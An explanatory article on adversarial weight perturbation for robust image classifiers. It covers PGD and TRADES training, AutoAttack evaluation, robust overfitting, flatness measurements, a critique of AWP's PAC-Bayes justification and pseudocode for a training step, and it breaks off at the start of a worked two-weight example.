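# Adversarial weight perturbation with a warm-up period in adversarial training

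## Adversarial training and its overfitting problem

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a technique for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to give correct answers on inputs that someone has altered to cause mistakes. It builds on adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a network trains on altered images instead of clean ones. At each training step, AWP also moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and moves the weights back. Some recipes omit the weight perturbation during a warm-up period, the first epochs (passes through the training data). AWP dates from 2020 and responds to a defect of adversarial training: if training goes on too long, the network becomes less robust on unseen images.

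### The training objective

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to a natural one but that the classifier gets wrong. To make the problem precise, researchers fix a limit on how much an attacker may change the input, called the input budget and written ε. Under the L-infinity norm, the most common in this literature, the budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An L2 budget instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

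Within the budget, the attacker wants the alteration that raises the network's loss the most. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for it in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(f_w(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here f_w is the network with weights w, y is the correct label, ℓ is the loss (normally cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability) and α is the step size. Each step moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The search usually starts from a random point within the allowed range. A common setting, called PGD-10, is ten steps of 2/255. Ten steps cover 20/255, more than the full width of the allowed range (16/255), so the attack can reach any corner of that range from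 any starting point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single objective. For n training images it reads:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_w(x_i'), y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current weights and then takes a normal gradient step on the altered batch. The extra gradient computations typically make adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

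PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the inner problem has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. The conjecture roughly held for their own network but failed badly for some later defences.

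### Natural accuracy, robust accuracy and TRADES

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. The attack must be specified because a stronger one may cause errors on images that the first did not, so any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

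Natural and robust accuracy can conflict. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the inputs are points on a line and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that reproduces the labels exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

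Their method, TRADES, turns this conflict into a setting that the user can adjust. Its loss is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{ \mathrm{CE}(f_w(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_w(x_i)\,\|\,f_w(x_i')\right)\right\}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image, which rewards natural accuracy. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted probability distributions for the clean and altered images differ. Because this term does not use the correct label, it penalises any change of prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

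The weight β sets the balance between natural and robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lifted robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and cut natural accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β to 5 lifted robust accuracy only to 50.6% and cut natural accuracy to 81.7%, so the trade-off worsened as β grew.

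### Why AutoAttack is the standard test

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few steps, so running the attack for longer adds little. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make that gradient exactly zero in computer arithmetic, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in nearly this state, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective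 again. They also criticise relying on one kind of attack.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

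An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack is particularly useful against gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients mislead an attacker.

Croce and Hein applied this test to 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and by more than ten points for 13. The one exception differed by 0.03 points. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0% and the TRADES network from 56.4% to 53.1%, whereas another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. A gap of a few points between PGD and AutoAttack is therefore normal, but a large gap is a warning, even with a reputable method. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports a TRADES run on CIFAR-100 that scored 28.7% under PGD-10 and 10.4% under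 AutoAttack. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

PGD is still the usual way to measure robustness during training, when the measurement is repeated after every epoch and compute time matters. Most training curves, including the one below, therefore show PGD accuracy.

### The running example

From here on, the example is a set-up that recurs in this literature. The network is a PreAct ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 variant that applies normalisation and activation before each convolution. The data are CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The input budget is 8/255 under the L-infinity norm, and the training attack is PGD-10 with steps of 2/255. Training lasts 200 epochs. The learning rate starts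 at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced AWP, reports robust accuracy during plain adversarial training on this schedule. For the first hundred epochs, robust accuracy rises on both the training and test images, and the gap between them stays small. Robust test accuracy peaks at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate, and the gap then widens. By epoch 200, the network correctly classifies about 84% of the training images under attack, but only about 43% of the test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalisation gap. In ordinary training on clean images, the corresponding gap stays below ten points.

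The drop in robust accuracy from its peak measures the practical damage better than the gap does. In a separate measurement with the 20-step attack PGD-20, over five runs, the best checkpoint (the saved model with the highest robust accuracy) reached 52.79% on test images and the last checkpoint 44.44%. Keeping the final checkpoint therefore loses more than eight percentage points, after nearly a hundred epochs of training that made the model worse.

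### Early stopping and ordinary regularisers

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this decline robust overfitting and showed that it occurs across datasets and training methods. With a larger network, a Wide ResNet, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% at the end of training. It fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. When they continued to train a published ImageNet model at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. With TRADES, it fell from 55.0% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10.

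This overfitting does not show up in natural accuracy. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% while robust accuracy fell by eight points. The training loss also looks normal, so detecting the problem requires attacking held-out images.

The learning-rate schedule does not explain the overfitting either, even though robust test performance peaks soon after the first learning-rate drop. Rice and colleagues tried gradual, cyclic and cosine schedules. Each gave a smoother curve, but performance still declined after its peak, and the peak was lower than with an abrupt drop. Larger networks did better at both the best and the last checkpoint, but the gap between the two remained.

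Early stopping was the remedy that worked. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the published results of TRADES, which had also relied on an early checkpoint. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms since Mądry and colleagues was therefore due to when people stopped training. Choosing the checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint by robust accuracy on those. For the PreAct ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only slightly below the 53.3% of the checkpoint with the best test score.

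They then tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting on the same network, tuning each one. L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights. Cutout blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 unlabelled images and uses an ordinary classifier to label them.

| Method | Best robust test accuracy (%) | Final robust test accuracy (%) |
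| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping with held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| L1 regularisation | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| L2 regularisation | 53.6 | 44.8 or 48.6 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Semi-supervised data | 59.8 | 52.9 |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, except for early stopping, which uses the chosen checkpoint. For L2 regularisation the paper prints two different final values, both below early stopping. The L1 and L2 penalties show the difficulty most clearly, because a weak penalty leaves the overfitting in place and a strong one closes the gap between training and test accuracy by lowering training accuracy to the test level. Combining a regulariser with early stopping gains at most 0.4 points over early stopping alone. Only extra data clearly improves on early stopping, reaching 59.8%, but robust accuracy then varies by almost ten points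 from epoch to epoch, so the checkpoint still has to be chosen carefully.

### Explanations offered since 2020

Researchers have not agreed on what causes the overfitting. One long-standing idea is that robust classification needs more labelled data than ordinary classification, which fits the success of the semi-supervised runs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several newer lines of work, including analyses of which adversarial examples drive the overfitting, arguments based on the stability of the training process, and arguments that robust generalisation requires a more expressive network. Other researchers attribute the overfitting to label noise.

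One partial remedy also changes the labels. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used knowledge distillation, which trains a network on another network's graded predictions instead of all-or-nothing labels. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) cite a gain from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 with this approach and propose an explanation.

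Their explanation is based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. A wheel is useful under attack because it helps the network rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10. But it also raises the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, which increases the loss if the label assigns all the probability to "car". Early in training, the loss is high and shared features help to reduce it. Later, the network can only reduce the training loss further by relying less on shared features and more on class-specific ones, which makes it less robust on test data. Graded labels allow some probability for "truck", so the network no longer has to make this shift to reduce the loss.

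To test this, Wei and colleagues used adversarial test images to measure how much the features behind the network's scores overlapped between classes. In a PreAct ResNet-18, the overlap grew from epoch 70 to the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had shrunk markedly by epoch 200. With distillation, the overlap hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints. The pattern is suggestive, and a simplified mathematical model of the data supports it, but the measurements are correlations, so the loss of shared features could accompany robust overfitting without causing it.

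*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that a network classifies robustly at its peak but not later. The network still classifies these images correctly when they are not attacked, but the margin around them has shrunk, probably because the network has memorised noise in the training images that an attacker can exploit. This would explain why natural accuracy holds up in the measurements of Rice and colleagues. AWP is based on a different observation, that after the peak the adversarial loss becomes much more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

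Whatever the cause, early stopping avoids the damage by giving up the rest of the training run. In the running example, it leaves the network at about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, when another hundred epochs would bring it to 84%. The network could learn more from those images, but under the standard objective, doing so makes it worse on new ones. Practitioners therefore want a way to train past epoch 103 without losing test robustness.

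## What perturbing the weights adds to perturbing the inputs

AWP trains directly against the sensitivity to weight changes that sets in after robust accuracy peaks. The reasoning is that the training and test losses are similar functions of the weights, with minima in slightly different places. The test loss at a minimum of the training loss is therefore probably low if that minimum is wide and flat, but can be high if it is narrow. Measurements link flatness to robust generalisation, but the link is weaker than this reasoning suggests, and the mathematical justification published with AWP is unsound.

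### One perturbation shared by many images

Plain adversarial training uses PGD to perturb each image separately, changing its pixels to raise the loss on that image. These changes have no effect on the other images in the batch. Every image passes through the same weights, however, so a weight perturbation has to raise the average loss over the batch, and so it works best when it exploits a weakness that many images share. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes the input perturbation as a local worst case and the weight perturbation as a global one.

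Let ρ(w) stand for the adversarial loss at weights w, which is the average loss over the training images after PGD has altered each of them. If the weights move by v, the loss rises by ρ(w + v) − ρ(w), and this rise measures how far the landscape is from flat. Adding it to the adversarial loss gives:

$$\min_w \left\{ \rho(w) + \big[\rho(w+v) - \rho(w)\big] \right\} = \min_w \rho(w+v)$$

The two ρ(w) terms cancel, so penalising sharpness amounts to minimising the loss at the perturbed weights. AWP then chooses the v that makes this loss as large as possible:

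$$\min_w \; \max_{v \in V} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i), \qquad V = \{v : \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l\}$$

The perturbation size γ limits the change to each layer's weights to a fraction of their norm. An absolute limit would not work, partly because weights differ greatly in size between layers. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 also leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged, so the same absolute limit would allow different relative changes in two networks that compute the same function.

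The cancellation also means the sharpness term always has the same weight as the adversarial loss. AWP has no counterpart to the β in TRADES, so the only way to strengthen the regularisation is to increase γ.

The maximum over v is taken outside the average, so all the images share one change to the weights. If it were taken inside, each image would have its own change. The loss would be at least as high, but the changes would no longer have to rely on anything the images have in common. In practice, the program averages over one batch and approximates the worst v with a gradient step.

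For small γ, a first-order expansion shows what the objective penalises:

$$\max_{v \in V} \rho(w+v) \approx \rho(w) + \gamma \sum_l \|w_l\| \, \|\nabla_{w_l}\rho(w)\|$$

The extra term is large in layers where the weights are large and the loss responds strongly to them. Where the gradient is close to zero, the next term in the expansion, which depends on curvature, dominates. An L2 penalty, by contrast, shrinks all weights whether or not the loss is sensitive to them. This difference may help explain why AWP can succeed even though L2 regularisation did little in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

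### How the landscape changes during training

The original case for AWP rests on plots of the weight loss landscape. To make one, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* draws a random Gaussian direction d and computes the adversarial loss at a series of points along it:

$$g(\alpha) = \rho(w + \alpha d)$$

Before plotting, each convolutional filter in d is scaled to the norm of the matching filter in w. A step of a given α therefore moves every filter by the same fraction of its own norm, which makes plots of different networks comparable.

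Two earlier groups looked for a link between such plots and robust generalisation and did not find the expected one. They computed the adversarial images once, against the original weights, and reused them at every point along the line. PGD computes an adversarial image for particular weights. Once the weights move, the old image is no longer the worst one available, and the loss on it can lie far below the true adversarial loss of the new network. The curve then looks flat even where the true landscape is steep. The AWP plots avoid this because PGD is rerun at every point.

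In the running example, the landscape stays very flat up to the peak at epoch 103, then becomes steadily sharper as the robust generalisation gap widens. The two changes also coincide under other learning-rate schedules. The gap exceeds ten points after about epoch 120 with a cosine schedule and after about epoch 175 with a cyclic one, and the landscape sharpens at about the same time in each case. On SVHN, the sharpening starts when robust accuracy peaks, at around epoch 10. The pattern also appears on CIFAR-100, with two other architectures and under an L2 input budget. Sharpening therefore does not simply reflect the number of epochs or an abrupt cut in the learning rate. It could still be a by-product of fitting the training images too closely, rather than a cause of the gap.

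The plots seem fairly reliable, since curves along ten random directions had nearly the same shape and two-dimensional plots were consistent with them. The two-dimensional plots took about four days per network on one graphics card, compared with two hours for the curves.

The pattern is similar across training methods at the end of training. TRADES, early stopping, MART (which puts extra weight on misclassified images) and RST (which adds unlabelled images) all produced flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than plain adversarial training, although none of them was designed to flatten the landscape.

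Early stopping, however, gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap of all these methods, though not the best robust test accuracy. Test accuracy equals training accuracy minus the gap, and flatness seems to affect only the gap, so a flat landscape is useful only if the network also fits its training images well. The early-stopped network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, so its test accuracy was below the best even with a small gap.

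### Measuring flatness

Networks are hard to compare by looking at curves. Changing the optimiser or using a smaller batch can make a network more robust while its landscape looks less flat. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) therefore defined two numerical measures in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. Both measure how much the adversarial loss rises when the weights move within a region shaped like V, so lower values mean a flatter landscape.

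Average-case flatness is the mean rise in loss over random weight changes of up to half of each layer's weight norm. Worst-case flatness is the largest rise an attack can find by changing weights and images together, with the weight change capped at 0.00075 of each layer's norm. For plain adversarial training, average-case flatness was 1.21 and worst-case flatness was 6.48. The worst-case rise was therefore over five times the average-case rise, even though the cap on weight changes was more than 600 times smaller.

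They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with each of about twenty methods. The table shows results for some of these methods, without early stopping. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, and the flatness figures come from 1,000 test images.

| Method | Robust test accuracy (%) | Robust training accuracy (%) | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
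| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 56.8 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (stronger image augmentation) | 46.0 | 52.1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 45.7 | 56.9 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 43.8 | 70.0 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| TRADES | 43.3 | 84.2 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat minima) | 41.4 | 53.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation function | 40.0 | 94.4 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8 | 92.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
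| Plain adversarial training | 37.2 | 89.3 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all the models tested, average-case flatness correlated strongly with adversarial loss on test images (a Pearson coefficient of 0.85). The flatness of the ordinary loss on unaltered images correlated only weakly with it (0.27), so a useful measure of flatness has to include the attack. Flatness also worsened during training as robust overfitting set in, and early stopping selected flatter points.

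A flatter landscape does not always come with greater robustness, though. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest landscape on the average-case measure but ranked well below AWP in robust accuracy. Networks with SiLU activations had a sharper landscape than the baseline but were more robust.

The coefficient of 0.85 is also a correlation between flatness and loss, and loss can fall without any gain in accuracy. An overfitted network can be very confident in its wrong answers, and making it less confident lowers the loss even if every answer stays the same. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, nearly halved the average-case flatness figure but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the network's confidence.

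Worst-case flatness, which AWP tries to improve, had a weaker correlation with adversarial loss, at 0.54. This comparison cannot settle which sort of flatness matters more, or show that AWP was wrong to choose worst-case over random perturbations, because the worst-case measure is also less reliable. It depends heavily on the size of the region, and just retraining the baseline changed it from about 6.5 to 5.1. This kind of noise weakens any correlation.

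AWP flattened the landscape by both measures, and the difference in the worst-case figure (6.48 against 2.68) is much larger than the change from retraining. Yet the AWP network looked particularly sharp in plots along adversarial directions. These plots extend to 0.025 of each layer's norm, over 30 times the distance used for the worst-case figure, so AWP may flatten the landscape close to the trained weights but leave steep slopes further out.

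AWP cut the robust generalisation gap from 52 points to 11. About 32 of those 41 points came from lower accuracy on the training images, and fewer than 9 from higher accuracy on the test images. The AWP network ended at 57% on its training images, close to the 60% that the early-stopped network reaches in the running example. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AWP helped here by finding better weights at a moderate level of fit rather than by learning the training images more thoroughly.

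### Flat weights and altered inputs

Robustness to changes in the weights does not guarantee robustness to altered inputs. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) analysed the connection mathematically in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* and concluded that flatness implies robustness only in a small neighbourhood of an input. Further away, flatness can mislead, because many adversarial examples lie in broad, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

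Even the local guarantee has a flaw. Walter and colleagues derive a radius within which an input should be safe, but *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample to their formula. The formula omits a first-order term because the loss gradient is supposed to be zero at a minimum, but only the average gradient is zero there, and the gradients of individual examples can still be large.

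Opazo's counterexample uses three training examples with the same input, 1. Two are labeled 1 and one is labeled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds, where the three gradients cancel although none is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss on a label-1 example by over 210 times what the formula allows. In five trained CIFAR-10 networks, small changes to the last layer's features also raised the loss by more than the formula's curvature term for every image tested.

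AWP makes no such guarantee, so the flaw does not affect it, but the flaw shows why AWP still needs the input attack. The weight perturbation acts on the average loss, which can be flat even when the loss on individual images is steep. PGD has to find those images one at a time. The weight step is meant to help the robustness learned on training images carry over to new ones.

### Checking the PAC-Bayes argument

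The theoretical case for that second claim uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new data of a network with random noise u added to its weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* applies a bound of this form, in which ρ now counts errors under attack and so lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{\text{new}}(w+u)\big] \le \rho(w) + \big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)\big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}$$

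The left side is the expected error on new data. On the right are the error on the n training images, the average rise in that error when noise moves the weights, and a complexity term. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy weights and a prior, which is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. (The paper first prints the logarithm without dividing it by n and corrects this in the next line.)

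In the argument, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of α‖w‖, so the complexity term depends only on α and n. The average rise is therefore the only part of the gap that training can influence. The worst-case rise is at least as large as the average rise, so AWP should lower the bound by minimising the worst-case rise.

The first problem is that the paper prints the KL term as 1/(2α) when it should be 1/(2α²). For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction, one centred on w and the other on zero, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), which equals 1/(2α²) when σ = α‖w‖. With α = 0.01, the correct value is 5,000 instead of 50. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, this raises the complexity term from 0.14 to 1.27. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the corrected bound is vacuous at this noise level.

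The step from average to maximum has a more serious flaw, because it is valid only if the maximum is taken over a region that contains the noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation α‖w‖ in each of d weights has a length of about α‖w‖√d. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so √d is about 3,300, and with α = 0.01 the noise is about 33 times as long as the weight vector. AWP with γ = 0.01 searches only up to a hundredth of the weight vector's length. The noise therefore falls far outside the region AWP searches, and the maximum inside that region does not bound the average over the noise.

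For the noise to fit inside AWP's region, α must shrink to about γ/√d, or 0.000003. The KL term then grows to about 55 billion and the complexity term comes to about 4,200, while the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. No value of α makes the noise fit while keeping the bound informative. A smaller problem is that the prior must be fixed before anyone sees the data, but its width here depends on the norm of the trained weights.

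Experiments outside adversarial training also suggest that worst-case training over a small region does not control the effect of large noise. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares random weight perturbation with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes the gradient at worst-case nearby weights. SAM did better than every form of random perturbation tested when the random changes to the weights were small, but did poorly when they were large.

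The PAC-Bayes argument is thus best read as motivation for AWP. It gives a reason to suspect that sharp minima generalise badly, but it does not prove that AWP's particular perturbation will help, so that claim depends on experiments.

### Curvature and gradient noise over training

A more recent paper, *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024, revised July 2026), replaces this hypothetical noise with the randomness of training. Each update uses one batch, so its gradient differs from the gradient over the whole training set, and this gradient noise makes the weights fluctuate. The paper models these fluctuations and includes them in a PAC-Bayes bound, which then changes from epoch to epoch.

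Their main quantity is the curvature-weighted variance. In each direction, they multiply the curvature λ of the adversarial loss by the variance σ² of the weights along that direction, and then add up the results. The total is large when the weights fluctuate in directions where the loss is steeply curved. If training has settled into a steady state, the contribution of one direction is:

$$\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{c}{2 - \eta\lambda/(1+\kappa)}$$

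Here η is the learning rate, κ is the momentum (0.9 in the experiments) and c is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. The formula holds only while λ is below 2(1 + κ)/η. Above that limit, the updates overshoot and the fluctuations grow without bound. At the running example's learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the limits are 38, 380 and 3,800.

This gives an account of robust overfitting in three steps:

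1. Until epoch 100, the high learning rate keeps the network out of sharply curved regions.
2. The first cut in the learning rate shrinks the fluctuations almost at once, before the curvature has had time to change. The curvature-weighted variance falls, and robust test accuracy jumps.
3. The lower learning rate also lets the network move into sharper regions, where it can fit the training images more closely. Curvature and gradient noise both grow, the curvature-weighted variance rises again, and robust test accuracy declines.

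Xu and Zhang tested this on the network and schedule of the running example by estimating the 20 directions of highest curvature at every epoch. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold. In ordinary training on clean images, both fell close to zero after the second cut in the learning rate, whereas the highest curvature kept growing in adversarial training.

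The formula suggests that gradient noise contributes more to the rise than curvature does. Far below the stability limit, λ barely affects the right-hand side. Quadrupling the highest curvature from a starting value of 38 or less multiplies the result by at most 1.5, whereas doubling the noise doubles it.

They also offer a reason for adversarial training to need high curvature. For small input budgets, the adversarial loss is roughly the clean loss plus a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to the pixels. This penalty adds curvature with respect to the weights, and under an L2 budget the added curvature tends to grow as that sensitivity shrinks. On this view, a robust network's loss cannot be flat in every weight direction. The derivation is much weaker for L-infinity budgets, which the experiments use, because the added term then counts only pixel values for which the gradient is exactly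 zero.

The evidence for the whole account is also limited by how Xu and Zhang estimate the bound's entropy term, which grows as the fluctuations shrink. They argue that its growth after a learning-rate cut is too small to cancel the benefit of lower variance, but they estimate it from only 20 directions. A tenfold fall in variance raises the term by about 0.1 over 20 directions, but by more than 50,000 over all 11 million. They also say that their estimates track trends and are not calibrated values of the bound.

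A second weakness is that their batch-size experiments fit the account poorly. Larger batches reduced gradient noise by orders of magnitude and left curvature much the same, which should have lowered the curvature-weighted variance and helped. Instead, robust test performance declined more in late training. Xu and Zhang attribute this to the entropy term, which they treat as secondary when explaining the learning-rate cut, and this freedom to appeal to either term makes their account hard to refute.

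Their measurements on AWP are more informative than the bound. With γ = 0.01 and no warm-up period, AWP limited the growth of both curvature and gradient noise late in training and kept the curvature-weighted variance under better control. This matches the flatter landscapes in the earlier plots.

Raw curvature must be interpreted carefully because it depends on the scale of the weights. When Stutz and colleagues doubled the weights of their baseline in a way that left its robustness unchanged, the highest curvature fell from 1,990 to 505. When they halved the weights, it rose to 7,936. They found no correlation between the highest curvature and robustness across different models, although curvature did rise with overfitting within a single run. Scale probably does not explain the result for AWP, because AWP tends to produce smaller weights in the deeper layers, which by itself would raise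 curvature.

AWP's training loss also remained high, and the part of the bound that reflects how far the weights are from the best local fit drifted steadily. The 20th-highest curvature stayed constant, whereas it grew in plain adversarial training. Xu and Zhang interpret this to mean that AWP penalises curvature too much, including in directions the network needs to learn robust features. The low training accuracy that Stutz and colleagues measured for AWP fits this interpretation. Xu and Zhang suggest penalising curvature selectively, so that the network can fit the training images better while keeping AWP's benefit on new ones, but they have not built or tested such a method. They tested only one perturbation size, applied from the first epoch, so a smaller perturbation or a later start might avoid some of the underfitting.

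## Computing one training step with both perturbations

An existing adversarial training program needs only a few extra lines to perturb the weights as well as the images.

### The procedure

The step starts like plain adversarial training, with PGD altering the images in the batch while the weights stay at w. Let L(w) be the average loss on these altered images, which then stay fixed. The program takes the gradient of L with respect to the weights and builds the perturbation v from it, layer by layer:

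$$v_l \leftarrow \Pi_{\gamma}\left(v_l + s\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{\nabla_{w_l} L(w+v)}{\|\nabla_{w_l} L(w+v)\|}\right), \qquad \Pi_\gamma(v_l) = v_l \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\gamma\|w_l\|}{\|v_l\|}\right)$$

Here v starts at zero and s is a step size. Dividing the gradient by its norm keeps only its direction, and multiplying by the norm of the layer's weights scales the update to their size. The projection Π shortens any layer's perturbation that exceeds the limit.

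By default, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* sets the step size s to γ divided by the total number of weight steps. A single step then reaches the limit exactly, and several steps cannot add up to more than it, so the projection has an effect only with a larger step size.

The program then adds v to the weights, computes the training gradient there, updates the weights and subtracts v. With learning rate η, the result is:

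$$w \leftarrow (w + v) - \eta \nabla L(w+v) - v \;=\; w - \eta \nabla L(w+v)$$

The two copies of v cancel, so this is ordinary gradient descent from w, except that the gradient comes from a nearby network with a higher loss. In pseudocode, with the default step counts:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    x_adv = x + uniform noise in [-eps, eps]
    repeat 10 times:                        # PGD at the unmoved weights
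        x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(grad_x loss(w, x_adv, y))
        clip x_adv to within eps of x and to valid pixel values
    g = grad_w loss(w, x_adv, y)            # direction of the weight step
    for each layer l:
        v[l] = gamma * norm(w[l]) * g[l] / norm(g[l])
    w = w + v
    h = grad_w loss(w, x_adv, y)            # training gradient
    w = w - learning_rate * h
    w = w - v
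```

During a warm-up period the program sets v to zero, which leaves plain adversarial training.

This listing resets v to zero after each batch and computes the norms separately for each layer. The published pseudocode does not show the reset, so anyone following it literally would run the next PGD attack against weights perturbed for the previous batch. The published formula prints the norms without a layer index, although the text specifies a layer-wise update.

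PGD finishes before the weights change, so the altered images are computed for w, while the objective strictly requires the worst images for the network at w + v. A program can get closer to the objective by alternating, which means running PGD again at w + v, taking another weight step, and repeating. The default of one alternation leaves this mismatch, which should be small when v is small.

### The TRADES version

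For TRADES, L is the TRADES loss rather than the cross-entropy on altered images, and the program computes both of its terms at the moved weights w + v. As in TRADES without AWP, PGD maximises only the Kullback–Leibler term. PGD must start slightly away from the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. The weight step then raises the whole loss, including the cross-entropy on clean images, so the weight perturbation also works against natural accuracy. In the plain version, the weight step does not use clean images. MART and RST similarly replace L with their own losses.

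The weight step can use only some of the images that the training gradient uses. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) trained on several versions of each image, one with simple crops and flips and the others with stronger augmentation. To save time, they computed v from the simple versions alone, then took the training gradient on all versions at the moved weights.

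### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has one layer with two weights, w = (3, 4), and its loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_1^2 + 9w_2^2\right)$$

The loss curves nine times as sharply along w₂ as along w₁. The gradient is (w₁, 9w₂) and the norm of the weights is 5. With γ = 0.01, the perturbation therefore has length 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step works out as follows:

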